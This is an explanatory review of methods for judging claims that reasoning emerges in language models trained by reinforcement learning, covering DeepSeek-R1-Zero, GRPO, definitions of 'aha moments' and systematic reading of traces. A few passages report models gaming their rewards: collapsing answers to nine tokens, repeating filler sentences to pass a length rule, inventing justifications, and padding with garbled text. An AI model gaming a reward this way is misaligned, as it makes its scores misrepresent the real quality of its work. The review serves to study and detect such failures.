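# Detecting emergent reasoning in language models trained by reinforcement learning: reading outputs and measuring scores

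## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and the first claims of emergence

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often pages of it, before it answers. OpenAI introduced the first well-known ones, the o1 series, in 2024, and published little about how it trained them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for training one. It also claimed that reasoning had emerged in its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had started to check its work and abandon bad approaches during training even though the engineers had never shown it how to do either. This claim attracted at least as much interest as the recipe.

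Researchers support claims of emergent reasoning in two ways. They read some of a model's outputs and find passages that look like reasoning, or they compute statistics over many outputs, such as the share of correct answers or the average length. DeepSeek did both. Knowing how such a model is trained helps in judging what either method can establish.

### Base models, sampling and traces

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of writing. The result, before any reinforcement learning or training to follow instructions, is called a base model. A base model continues text, so if it is given a maths problem, it may continue with a solution, a second problem, or a forum argument about the first one, because the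 web contains all of these.

The model supplies only probabilities. A program generates text by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, appending it, and running the model again. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Suppose the model gives "so" a probability of 80% and "wait" 20% at some point in a solution. At temperature 1, the program draws "wait" one time in five. At temperature 0.5 it does so about one time in seventeen, and at temperature 2, one time in three. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question, and how often a particular word appears depends partly on a setting that has nothing to do with training. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the January report, used a temperature of 0.6 and averaged scores over several answers per question. It reports that always taking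 the most likely token led to repetitive text and to scores that varied widely from one version of the model to another.

The text a model writes before its final answer is called its trace, or chain of thought. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Comparing checkpoints is the usual way to find out when a behaviour appeared.

### Rewarding answers

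In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model answers a question several times, an automatic check marks each answer, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The check might compare a final number with the known solution or run a program against test cases. Nobody supplies the intermediate steps. Zero-RL means applying RLVR directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case. The more polished DeepSeek-R1 was first fine-tuned on thousands of worked examples, so it is much poorer evidence about what reinforcement learning does by itself.

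DeepSeek's algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Older methods usually train a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward an answer should expect. GRPO does without it and compares each answer with the others in its group:

score of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Take one question and eight sampled answers, two of them right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives:

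| Right answers in the group | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Score of a right answer | Score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none | no signal |

Training then adjusts the model so that answers with positive scores become more probable and answers with negative scores become less probable. A rare success leads to a large adjustment. The full formula also caps how much the training can gain from changing an answer's probability in one update, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy. According to the supplement to the DeepSeek-AI Team's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the paper that Nature published in September, DeepSeek periodically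 replaced the reference copy with the latest model. This weakened the penalty's limit on drift, so over thousands of steps the model could end up a long way from where it started.

This rule assigns one score to the whole answer, which matters for any claim about reasoning. If a trace follows a dead end for two pages and then reaches the right number, training reinforces the dead end as strongly as the step that solved the problem.

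The rule works only if the model already gets some answers right. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for Nature, gave the example of a group of fifteen guesses in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. If all fifteen are wrong, the model receives no learning signal. DeepSeek therefore needed a base model that already guessed fairly well. On Kambhampati's account, training takes a correct answer from somewhere among the model's top fifteen guesses and makes it the top one.

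### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

The starting model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and which the company had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. For the reinforcement learning, engineers put each question in a short template with instructions to write the reasoning between one pair of tags and then the answer between another. The template included no request for reflection and no recommended strategy. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as deliberate, so that the team could watch what developed by itself.

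The rewards were equally simple. An accuracy reward checked the final answer. Maths answers had to appear in a fixed format so that a simple rule could check them, and a compiler ran programming solutions against test cases. A format reward checked that the reasoning was between its tags. DeepSeek decided against using a neural network to judge the answers or the individual steps, because models under heavy training tend to find bad outputs that score well with such a judge. So no part of the reward depended on the quality of the reasoning, and nonsense could earn as much as careful checking if it led to the right answer.

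The main result was on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. At points throughout training, the team sampled 16 responses to each question and averaged their accuracy, a measure it called pass@1. This average rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over training. When the team sampled 64 answers per question and took the most common one, the finished model scored 86.7%. OpenAI's o1-0912, the comparison model, scored 74.4% on pass@1 and 83.3% when the most common of 64 answers was used.

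Many accounts say DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The Nature supplement also gives 77.9% for the model, compared with 37.8% for the average human competitor, while the January report gives 71.0%. The two versions of the paper differ by about seven points, but the model improved a great deal by either figure.

The supplement also reports accuracy by difficulty level on MATH, an older set of competition problems. On the three easiest levels, the model quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. Accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4, and from about 55% to 90% on level 5, the hardest. Most of the improvement later in the run therefore came from hard problems.

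The average response on the training questions also grew throughout the run, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nobody had rewarded length. DeepSeek described this as the model learning to use more "thinking time", and called the growth an intrinsic development in the model. The length curve alone does not establish this, because the choice of algorithm can also affect length. DeepSeek notes in the supplement that the standard alternative to GRPO may implicitly penalise long responses, and other researchers later traced some of the growth in runs of this kind to a bias in GRPO.

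### The "aha moment"

The best-known part of the report is an extract from an intermediate checkpoint. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and arrives at a fourth-degree equation, x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. DeepSeek cut some lines here, and the extract resumes with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The model writes that it will re-evaluate the problem step by step, writes out the original equation again, and squares both sides.

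The model restarts along the route it had just taken. The fourth-degree equation was correct, and it factors into two quadratics, one of which yields the answer. The missing lines may contain a mistake that prompted the restart. The extract stops before any final answer, so a reader cannot tell whether the second attempt went better than the first.

*DeepSeek-R1* presents this passage as an illustration of a phase in which the model learned to spend more time on a problem by reconsidering its first approach. DeepSeek wrote that it was an aha moment for its researchers too, and that it showed them "the power and beauty of reinforcement learning". Researchers soon raised doubts about how much one such passage can show. Even taken at face value, it is a different kind of evidence from the rest of DeepSeek's report.

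The score curve averages over many answers at many points in training. It was meant to show that reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples, made the model much better at competition maths. It shows this well, but contains no information about how the model improved. The length curve was meant to show that the model had learned to use more computation on problems. It shows that the model produced more tokens, but not what those tokens did.

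The remaining claim, and the most interesting, was that the model had acquired particular behaviours, namely revisiting its earlier steps and exploring alternatives, and that these "arise spontaneously". Neither curve could establish this, so the claim depended on the extract. The extract shows what DeepSeek had in mind, but someone chose it, and the January report did not include a count of such passages. A reader could not tell from it whether that checkpoint produced them in half its answers or in one out of ten thousand, or whether the base model had produced them as well. If the base model had, the behaviour did not emerge in training, however much more common it became.

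DeepSeek reported solid average scores that did not measure the behaviour, and one vivid example of it without saying how often it occurred. It presented both in the same section without explaining how they were related.

### Peer review

The paper was then reviewed by a scientific journal, which is unusual for a large language model. Nature published the revised version on September 17, 2025. According to Elizabeth Gibney's news report in Scientific American, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the DeepSeek team toned down its human-like descriptions of the model in response to the referees' comments. The team also clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data, and added material on safety.

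The clarification about data may matter more than the change of tone. In the Nature supplement, DeepSeek says it trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately use text from other models. It concedes that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model "has been exposed to a significant volume of reasoning trace data". According to the supplement, this exposure lets the base model generate plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning picks out and strengthens the good ones. This explanation is close to Kambhampati's account and much more modest than the January description of a model that develops advanced strategies autonomously.

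DeepSeek also trained a smaller base model, Qwen-32B, with more than 10,000 steps of large-scale reinforcement learning, after which it scored only 47.0% on AIME 2024. A Qwen model of the same size scored 72.6% after fine-tuning on text generated with DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek concluded that further progress may require stronger base models as well as more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek put the cost of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run at about $202,000, while Scientific American gives roughly $6 million for the base model. This evidence doesn't prove that the base model could already reason, but it is a reason to examine the base model before crediting the reinforcement learning.

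The revised version also supplied some of the missing frequencies by counting reflective words as training progressed. These counts are better evidence than one extract, though they don't directly measure useful reflection.

Two of the referees have since commented publicly on the work. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, told Gibney that the evidence was now fairly clear that "you can get very high performance just using pure reinforcement learning". Kambhampati was much less convinced that the outputs were evidence of the process behind them. He told Science News that people had read too much human thinking into them, and that it was strange to train on outcomes alone and then "delude yourself that it learned something about the process". In his view, a high score on a fixed benchmark is also inconclusive, since the model's training data may have included the answers.

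The two referees' views are compatible, because Tunstall was discussing the scores and Kambhampati was discussing what explains them. The training could work as well as DeepSeek said even if the account of what the model learned remains unproven. Suppose another laboratory repeats the run, gets the same curves, and finds an equally striking passage in its model's outputs. What else would it have to show before it could fairly say that reasoning had emerged?

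## What it can mean for reasoning to emerge

If a laboratory repeated DeepSeek's run and claimed that reasoning emerged, the evidence it needed would depend on what it meant. The claim could be about the model's vocabulary, its behaviour, its scores or how it arrives at its answers, and good evidence for one of these may be worthless for another. "Emerged" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that something was absent before training, that it appeared suddenly, or that nobody rewarded it.

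### Five claims in one sentence

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes new words | Reflective words are nearly absent from the base model's outputs and common in the trained model's, on the same problems and with the same sampling settings | The base model already writes them about as often, or the trained model hardly writes them either |
| The model behaves in a new way: it checks steps, backtracks or changes method | Readers who don't know which model wrote a passage find the behaviour much more often after training | They find it just as often in the base model, or the apparent checks check nothing |
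| The behaviour raises accuracy | Accuracy falls when researchers prevent the behaviour and change nothing else, or rises when they induce it | Accuracy is as good or better without it |
| The model solves problems that the base model could not | The trained model solves problems on which the base model fails even in a very large number of attempts | The base model also solves them, given enough attempts |
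| The written steps produce the answer | Changing a step changes the answer accordingly | The answer stays the same when researchers delete or corrupt the steps it supposedly rests on |

Some of the five claims are often true when others are false, even though a passage in which a model writes "wait", goes back over its work and ends with the right answer seems to support all five.

A model's words can change while its method stays the same. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares how two models of the same size found the coefficient of x²y⁶ in (3x/5 − y/2)⁸. A Qwen maths model stated the binomial theorem, substituted the numbers and got 63/400. The other model, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek-R1, used the same theorem and got the same answer, but it began with "Okay, so I need to find" and added a "Hmm" and a "Wait, just to make sure I didn't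 make any mistakes". The Qwen model also wrote some Python code to confirm its result, a check that a count of reflective words would miss.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the human-sounding tone is more than style. Models with this tone used it more on harder puzzles and were less likely to get stuck repeating themselves on the hardest ones. But these models had learned much else from DeepSeek-R1's text, so the comparison can't show that the tone reduced the repetition. It is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek produced the human-sounding models by fine-tuning.

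Accuracy can rise sharply under reinforcement learning without the model starting to write words such as "wait". In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted "wait" in the outputs of 120 models and checkpoints. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, a zero-RL model built on Qwen2.5-32B, scored 91.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 10.8% for its base model. It wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. In the team's own run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 16.9% to 76.0%, and the last checkpoint never wrote the word. Across 18 zero-RL runs from base models whose outputs lacked "wait", the median gain in accuracy was 42.9 points, and in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 uses per thousand tokens. Other openers, such as "hmm" and "let me check", did not take its place.

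For these models, the runs refute the claim about new words. They don't settle the claim about behaviour, because a model can go back and correct a step without using words that signal the correction.

In a further experiment, Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces containing sentences that opened with "Wait", after which the model wrote the word 7.52 times per thousand tokens. They then trained it by reinforcement learning for 400 steps. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and "wait" disappeared from a sample of about 3 million tokens. A length limit might have explained the loss, because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers had hit it and received no reward, but the word also disappeared when the team raised the limit. This model evidently did better without the habit of writing "wait", although other training recipes have made other models use the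 word more.

Even a large gain in accuracy does not show that a model can solve anything new. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts and the trained model solves it half the time, a hundredfold improvement. The base model would still have a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts, so training has made the model more reliable at something it could already do. Part of Open-Reasoner-Zero's gain in accuracy may come from learning to work with its prompt template, since the base model scores low with that template, as Kou and colleagues note.

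The claim that the written steps produce the answer is the hardest to test by reading, because a model can write the same steps even if it reached the answer some other way. Researchers have to interfere with the steps and see whether the answer changes. They may well find that only some of the steps affect it.

### Absent before, sudden, or unrewarded

The word "emergent" was already causing confusion before reasoning models appeared. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, found at least four uses of it in research on language models. Some researchers mean a property that a model was not explicitly trained to have. Others mean nearly the opposite, a property that the model learned from its pretraining data. A third group means something that larger models have and smaller ones lack, which the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the most common definition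 in the academic literature. A fourth group also requires the change to be sharp and unpredictable. People who write about reinforcement learning have adopted this vocabulary, but they compare earlier and later checkpoints instead of small and large models.

If "emerged" means that something was absent before, whether a behavior emerged depends on the starting point. OLMo-3 can be compared across stages of training because its developers released checkpoints from every stage. Kou and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version wrote "wait" at most 0.04 times per thousand tokens during pretraining. The rate was 4.03 after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces, and 4.94 in the finished base model. During zero-RL it peaked at 17.0 and ended at 12.4. So in OLMo-3 the word emerged during mid-training, when the model had examples to copy. The base version of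 Xiaomi's MiMo-7B also wrote the word often, at 4.95 per thousand tokens, and zero-RL raised this to 6.62.

An increase in an existing behaviour can still be informative. Kou and colleagues inserted an arithmetic error into partial solutions and checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. It did in 47.1% of cases with OLMo-3's base model and 73.7% after zero-RL. After error-free steps, the rate rose only from 19.9% to 25.4%. For OLMo-3, the claim about new words is false because the base model already used "wait", but the claim about behaviour has some support because the model reacts to planted errors more often after training.

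"Absent" also needs a threshold. The exception among the 18 runs was General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, whose base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote it about once per 3,400 tokens. Kou and colleagues treat any rate below 0.05 per thousand tokens as absence, and by that standard the word emerged in this run. They suspect it was latent in the base model, whose developers had increased the share of reasoning and synthetic text late in pretraining, but they could not establish whether that text included reasoning traces.

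Suddenness is a separate matter, and a poor guide to importance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout its training run, with no particular moment at which long answers appeared. Suppose a model checks its work in 2% of traces at the start of training and the share rises steadily to 40% by the end. The behaviour was there from the start and grew gradually, but the increase would still be a major change, and if the checks caught errors it would matter far more than most jumps. How sudden a change looks also depends on the number of checkpoints. With only the first and the last, every change looks like a jump. Rogers and Luccioni make the same point about model sizes, and add that the choice of metric can create a jump by itself.

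Some real jumps are trivial. In OLMo-3's zero-RL run, the share of uses of "wait" followed by a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, mostly between steps 1,000 and 1,900. Kou and colleagues describe this as a change of level, not a gradual trend. Nobody had rewarded the change, but it affected only punctuation. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) argues that people have given the same label to sudden changes with very different mechanisms. It proposes looking for several tasks that improve at the same time, which would suggest that the model has acquired some structure the tasks share. This is a better test than the steepness of one curve.

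DeepSeek stressed the remaining sense, that nobody directly rewarded the behaviour. This is also the easiest sense to satisfy, because RLVR directly rewards almost nothing in a trace. Dead ends and verbal tics are therefore emergent in this sense, just as careful checks are.

A more interesting version of this claim is that the model had no examples to learn the behaviour from. Rogers and Luccioni argue that proving this would require showing that nothing in the training data could have taught the behaviour, and that no adequate method for this exists even when the data are public. The claim is implausible for DeepSeek-R1-Zero anyway, because DeepSeek says the base model was trained on a good deal of reasoning text. If emergence meant only that the developers were unaware of the examples, it would describe what the developers knew rather than how the model learned.

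*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) takes a complex-systems perspective and sets a more demanding standard, under which a system must form new internal abstractions that let it predict and solve problems more efficiently. It concludes that language models show emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence remains unproven. Neither a transcript nor a score would be enough to meet this standard, because neither describes what happens inside the model.

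### A formal definition of an "Aha!" moment

DeepSeek never defined its "aha moment". *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) gives a definition precise enough for a program to apply. The definition is based on reasoning shifts, points where a trace drops one approach for another. A shift counts only if it includes a written cue, such as "wait" or "this fails because", and a material revision, such as a rejected hypothesis or a new method. A program searches for the cue, and an AI judge then decides whether there was a material revision.

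An "Aha!" moment belongs to a problem q and a checkpoint k. It occurs if three conditions hold:

1. Prior failure: P(correct) on q is below δ₁ at every checkpoint before k.
2. Prior stability: P(shift) on q is below δ₂ at every checkpoint before k.
3. Performance gain: at checkpoint k, P(correct | shift) − P(correct) is greater than δ₃.

P(correct | shift) is the accuracy of the traces that contain a shift. All three thresholds default to 0.125, which d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro chose to match human labels as closely as possible. They estimate each probability from eight traces. One in eight is exactly 0.125, which is not below the threshold, so a single correct answer or a single shift at any earlier checkpoint rules the problem out.

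Take a model with a checkpoint every 50 steps, and consider one problem at step 500. The ten earlier checkpoints, from step 0 to step 450, have produced 80 traces, all wrong and none with a shift. The first two conditions hold. The eight traces at step 500 come out as follows:

| Traces at step 500 | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a shift | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Without a shift | 6 | 1 | 0.167 |
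| All | 8 | 3 | 0.375 |

The gain is 1.0 − 0.375 = 0.625, well above 0.125, so this is an "Aha!" moment.

The definition compares the accuracy of shifted traces with that of all traces, including the shifted ones. The gain therefore equals the difference in accuracy between traces with and without a shift, multiplied by the share of traces without one. In the example this is 0.833 × 0.75 = 0.625. The more common shifts become, the smaller the gain can be. If all eight traces had contained a shift and been correct, the gain would have been 1.0 − 1.0 = 0. The change would not meet the definition, even though the model would have gone from never solving the problem to always solving it, with a new behaviour in every trace.

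Two safeguards against chance make the full procedure even stricter. The first is a bootstrap test, which draws eight traces at random from the original eight, with repeats allowed, and does this 2,000 times to see whether the gain reliably stays above zero. In the worked example, about a tenth of these draws would include neither shifted trace, so the verdict would depend on how the program handles such draws. The second safeguard sets an event aside as provisional if the margin of error on either accuracy exceeds 0.08. A positive gain requires both right and wrong answers, and any such mix among eight traces has a margin of error above that limit. Applied literally, the rule would therefore exclude every event that eight traces can produce.

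The definition also excludes gradual improvement. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts at step 100, three at step 300 and six at step 500. After the first success, it can never have an "Aha!" moment on that problem. Yet we would expect roughly this pattern from GRPO, which makes many small updates.

Searching for cue words also misses changes of method that the model doesn't announce. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge this and had people read 100 responses without cue words from one of their models. The readers found no qualifying shifts. This is reassuring for a small Qwen model on maths problems, but less so for models that rarely use cue words.

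The definition is lenient in other respects. A model may fail eight times on a problem it could solve, and two traces that contain shifts may be correct for other reasons. The definition also doesn't require the behaviour to arise unprompted. The models in the study had already been instruction-tuned, and their prompts encouraged second thoughts. The crossword prompt even supplied a sentence for introducing them, "Wait, we need to reconsider."

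DeepSeek's own example would probably not qualify. It is a single passage, without the earlier checkpoints needed for comparison, and it is doubtful that it contains a shift. Under the study's instructions to human annotators, cue words don't count unless the method changes, and in the lines DeepSeek printed, the model starts again and squares both sides as before.

To identify sudden insight, which is what "aha" ordinarily means, it is reasonable to require failure, then a visible change of approach, then success. But the definition also excludes cases where every trace shifts, which looks like a mistake. The definition is much too strict as a test of whether reinforcement learning taught a model to reason better. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found very few events that met it, which is evidence against sudden, visible insights, but a model that had slowly learned to check its work could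 also produce very few such events.

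## What reading sampled outputs can show

A program can apply a definition like d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's to thousands of traces, but it will find only what the definition describes. Someone first has to notice a behaviour and decide it is worth defining, usually by reading what the model wrote. Reading is slow, and a few traces are weak evidence of how common a behaviour is, but reading can settle some questions that scores can't.

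### A second look that spoils the answer

A single genuine trace in which a model does something proves that the model can do it and refutes any claim that it never does, however the trace was found.

The Qwen Pilot team at Alibaba (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-base with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and read the outputs it produced during training. They hoped to find aha moments and did, but they also found the opposite, which they named the "Oops moment". In an Oops moment, the model has the right reasoning or intermediate answer, starts a redundant round of reflection, and changes the result to a wrong one. In one of the two traces they describe, the model wrote "Wait, let me double check...", brought in a condition about non-isomorphic cycle graphs that did not belong in the problem, and answered 15. In the other, it wrote "However, re-examining the problem..." and confidently gave the wrong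 answer, 17.

Two traces are enough to refute the idea that reflection always helps. They also suggest recording whether the answer was right before and after each second look, because counting the word "wait" doesn't distinguish corrected answers from spoiled ones. Suppose that in 100 traces with a second look, 12 answers go from wrong to right and 9 go from right to wrong. The net gain is three correct answers, but someone searching only for aha moments would find the 12 corrections and miss the 9 spoiled answers. Alibaba calls the Oops moment prevalent, but two traces can't support a claim about frequency.

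### Faults that a score hides

Reading outputs can also reveal that a model earned a good score in an unintended way. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) gave models a research goal and two competing ideas, and asked which idea had done better on a benchmark. A prediction counted as correct only if the model picked the right idea in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score about 25%. During reinforcement learning, a right answer earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model could gain or lose one more point depending on whether it included a reasoning tag and the label "Answer:".

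In one run, Mule and colleagues applied this reward directly to Qwen3-8B. Near step 24,000 the responses became very long and the reward fell sharply. The responses then shrank to nine tokens and stayed there, which is enough for the required format and a verdict but not for an argument. The reward still recovered to about its earlier level. The researchers added a penalty for responses under 600 characters and strengthened the penalty on drift, after which the model repeated three or four sentences before giving its verdict.

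| How they trained Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | What the traces were like |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only (DAPO) | 72.73% | Reasoning vanished; with the length penalty, a few sentences repeated |
| Fine-tuning on written reasoning, then DAPO | 71.35% | Consistent and coherent |
| Fine-tuning on written reasoning, then Dr. GRPO | 71.35% | Shrinking, often down to superficial justifications |
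| Fine-tuning on the correct verdicts only | 77.10% | None, by design |

Mule and colleagues don't make clear whether the 72.73% comes from before or after they added the length penalty. Either way, accuracy didn't show how good the reasoning was. Of the two models that scored 71.35%, one wrote coherent arguments, while the other would prefer an idea for being "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates.

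A graph of response length was enough to show the collapse to nine tokens, but it would not have shown the invented dates or the sentences repeated to satisfy a length rule.

Length can also mislead in the other direction. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a test on a 104-billion-parameter model in which responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. They found in the raw text that the model was giving its answer and then writing endless garbled text, because the format rule did not require it to stop. Somebody who saw only the length curve could have thought the model was learning to think for longer. The researchers changed the rule so that only responses that ended properly earned credit.

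### The same scenes at three stages of training

Reading outputs is more informative when the reader can compare responses to the same problems from different stages of training. *R³* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a model that directs a simulated robot arm to push eight coloured blocks around a table. From a view of the scene, the model writes its reasoning and then a short instruction, such as "move the red block left", which separate software carries out.

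One study compared traces from a base model, a version mid-trained on a stronger model's reasoning, and the mid-trained version after reinforcement learning, all on the same 30 scenes. The base model explored a good deal but unreliably, mentioning objects that were not there, backtracking without making progress, and issuing malformed instructions. Mid-training fixed most of these errors, but the reasoning became terse and went through the problem only once. After reinforcement learning, the model more often restated the task's constraints, kept track of progress, and chose its next step incrementally.

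On the task of arranging three blocks in a V, the success rates of the three versions were 21.1%, 33.3% and 69.2%. Training improved performance, and reading the outputs suggests how. It also shows that training did not introduce backtracking, because the base model already backtracked, though badly. Someone who had read only the final model's traces and seen it correct itself might have concluded otherwise.

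The reward penalised responses of fewer than 80 words, so the fuller reasoning after reinforcement learning was not entirely spontaneous. "More often" is also a loose way to describe a comparison of 30 scenes. Counts would be more useful, showing that the model tracked its progress in, say, 6 scenes before reinforcement learning and 21 after. To get such counts, the people reading the outputs have to agree on what qualifies as tracking progress.

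### Reading systematically

Researchers first decide which outputs the claim is about, for instance all answers the base model and the trained model give to a fixed set of problems under the same sampling settings. They then draw a random sample of these outputs and keep all of it, including outputs that are garbled, cut off or dull.

Next they write a codebook, which lists each category with a definition, an example that qualifies and a near miss that doesn't. The codebook must also state the unit being counted, because a trace with five rechecks counts once if the unit is a trace and five times if it is a passage. A typical entry is d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's rule that a cue word counts only if the method changes. It is best to write the codebook from one set of traces and apply it to another, since categories will always fit the traces they were based on.

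Then someone removes the model names and training steps from the traces and shuffles them, and at least two other people label them independently, without knowing which checkpoint wrote each one. A reader who knows that a trace comes from the trained model may read a phrase as a careful check that they would otherwise dismiss as a verbal tic. Hiding whether the final answer was right also helps, because a check looks more sensible when the answer is correct. Blinding is rarely perfect. In the robot study, malformed instructions would quite often have revealed which traces came from the base model.

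The fourth step is to measure agreement. Suppose two readers label 100 traces according to whether the model rechecks an earlier step:

| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: yes | 20 | 10 |
| Reader A: no | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 traces out of 100, which sounds good. But each of them says yes 30% of the time, and two people who handed out labels at random at that rate would both say yes on 9% of traces (0.3 × 0.3) and both say no on 49% (0.7 × 0.7). They would agree 58% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

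κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. These readers' agreement was about halfway between the two.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare behaviours, and reflection is often rare in a base model. If two readers both see reflection in 1 trace, both see none in 95, and split on the other 4, two each way, they agree 96% of the time, but kappa is only 0.31 because nearly all their agreement is on traces where neither saw reflection. A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are correct, since two readers who both mistake every "wait" for a real check will agree perfectly.

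Finally, the readers discuss the traces they disagreed on, revise the codebook and label a fresh batch. In a typical dispute, a model works out that the answer is 3 and then writes "So, 2 + 1 is indeed 3", which one reader labels a check and the other labels repetition. They might settle this by splitting the category into one for recomputing a result by another route and one for restating it.

### A taxonomy made by hand

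That line about 2 + 1 comes from a trace that Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) annotated by hand in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. The problem asks how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. DeepSeek-R1 reaches 3 almost at once. It then reconsiders three times what "half that much" could mean, and returns to 3 each time.

Marjanović and colleagues identified four stages by inspecting traces like this one. The model restates the problem, works through it to a first answer (the "bloom" cycle, usually the longest), goes back over that work in any number of "reconstruction" cycles, and settles on a final answer. The researchers could not divide traces at the model's own line breaks, because these did not reliably match the steps. They then applied the scheme to 400 traces, 100 from each of four kinds of task. GPT-4o labelled the traces using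 written rules and human-labelled examples, and the researchers inspected its labels. This is quicker than labelling by hand, but it is a weaker check than two independent readings, because people who are shown a proposed label may be inclined to accept it.

The labels showed that the restatement of the problem and the final decision each stayed about the same length across every kind of task. Most of the difference between tasks was in the reconstruction cycles. Some of these tried a new approach, but many repeated earlier reasoning, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination. In a problem about seating eight people at a round table, the model found the correct answer, 720, early on, but got 240 in its second and thirteenth cycles and 480 by the twentieth.

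After seeing rumination in the traces, researchers measured it as the share of five-word sequences in a trace that are repeats. This share rose with the difficulty of the maths problem. They probably wouldn't have thought to compute it without first reading the traces. It is only a proxy for rumination, because a model can keep rephrasing the same doubt without repeating five words in a row.

The taxonomy describes the fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1, not DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and it doesn't fit every model. Marjanović and colleagues later examined two other models and found that Qwen3 followed a similar pattern but OpenAI's gpt-oss followed a very different one. Researchers therefore have to read a new model's outputs before writing a codebook for it.

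### Five behaviours claimed for Ring-Zero

The largest recent claim based on excerpts comes from a team at Renmin University of China and Ant Group. Tang and colleagues applied zero-RL to a base model with a trillion parameters, and the result scored 84.2% on AIME 2026 after the first stage of training. They say that it spontaneously developed five "advanced cognitive behaviors", and they support them as follows:

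| Claimed behaviour | Support | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like asides | Three excerpts | "brain fart", "wing it", and a heading that reads "Genius Idea" |
| Structured format | One excerpt, plus sample solutions | Numbered steps with headings |
| Self-verification | One excerpt | A comparison with a known formula and a second look at an integral |
| Parallel reasoning | One excerpt | A section headed "Alternative Approach" |
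| "Context anxiety" | One excerpt | A decision to stop and guess |

They give no count for any of the five and no comparison with the base model. They report that their 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward to structure and verify its work, while the larger one did not. They give no figures for this difference either, and it is evidence about the effect of model size more than about the effect of reinforcement learning.

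The excerpts prove that the model can write such passages. In the self-verification excerpt, the model gives the right answer for the volume of liquid in a horizontal tank, and the formula and the integral agree. The check finds no error, so the excerpt doesn't show that the model can catch one.

The excerpt for parallel reasoning is weaker evidence. It asks how likely a bride is to enter a church if she steps towards it for each red rose she receives and away for each white one, with ten of each in the basket. According to Tang and colleagues, the model commits to an answer only when several independent lines of evidence converge. The first approach in the printed lines requires her to get ten steps ahead, which happens only if the first ten roses are all red, a chance of 1 in 184,756. The "alternative approach" gives the chance that she is ever ahead at all, which is 10/11. That is the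 sensible reading and the right answer, but the two approaches calculate the chances of different events, so the second can't confirm the first. The model may have resolved this in the sections that the excerpt omits.

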